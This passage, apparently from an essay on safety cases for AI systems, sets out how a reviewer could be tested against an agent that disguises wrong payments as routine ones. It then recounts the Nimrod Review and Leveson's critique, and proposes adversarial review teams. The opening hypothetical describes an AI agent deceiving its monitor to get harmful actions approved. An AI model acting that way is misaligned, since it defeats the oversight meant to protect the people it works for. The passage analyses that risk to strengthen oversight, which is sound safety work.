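A critic can now ask whether the reviewer would be as good at catching a wrong payment that the agent has disguised as a routine one. If reviewers miss half of the disguised payments and all the wrong payments are disguised, a wrong payment goes through once in 2,000 sessions. The developer could answer with tests in which other people try to get disguised payments approved by the reviewers. The question would not have come up if the developer had reported only the agent's failure rate.

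There is less evidence that safety cases prevent accidents than that red-teaming finds weaknesses. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod whose safety case had been completed the year before caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, found that the safety case had missed the design flaws that caused the fire, although its purpose was to find such flaws. The people responsible for the safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for about thirty years.

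Leveson has criticised safety cases for encouraging this mistake, since people who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She would have them look for ways it could be unsafe. A regulator could get some of the same benefit by giving the developer's evidence to a second team and paying it to argue against release. That team should also be free to run its own tests, because the developer has already chosen which evidence to include.
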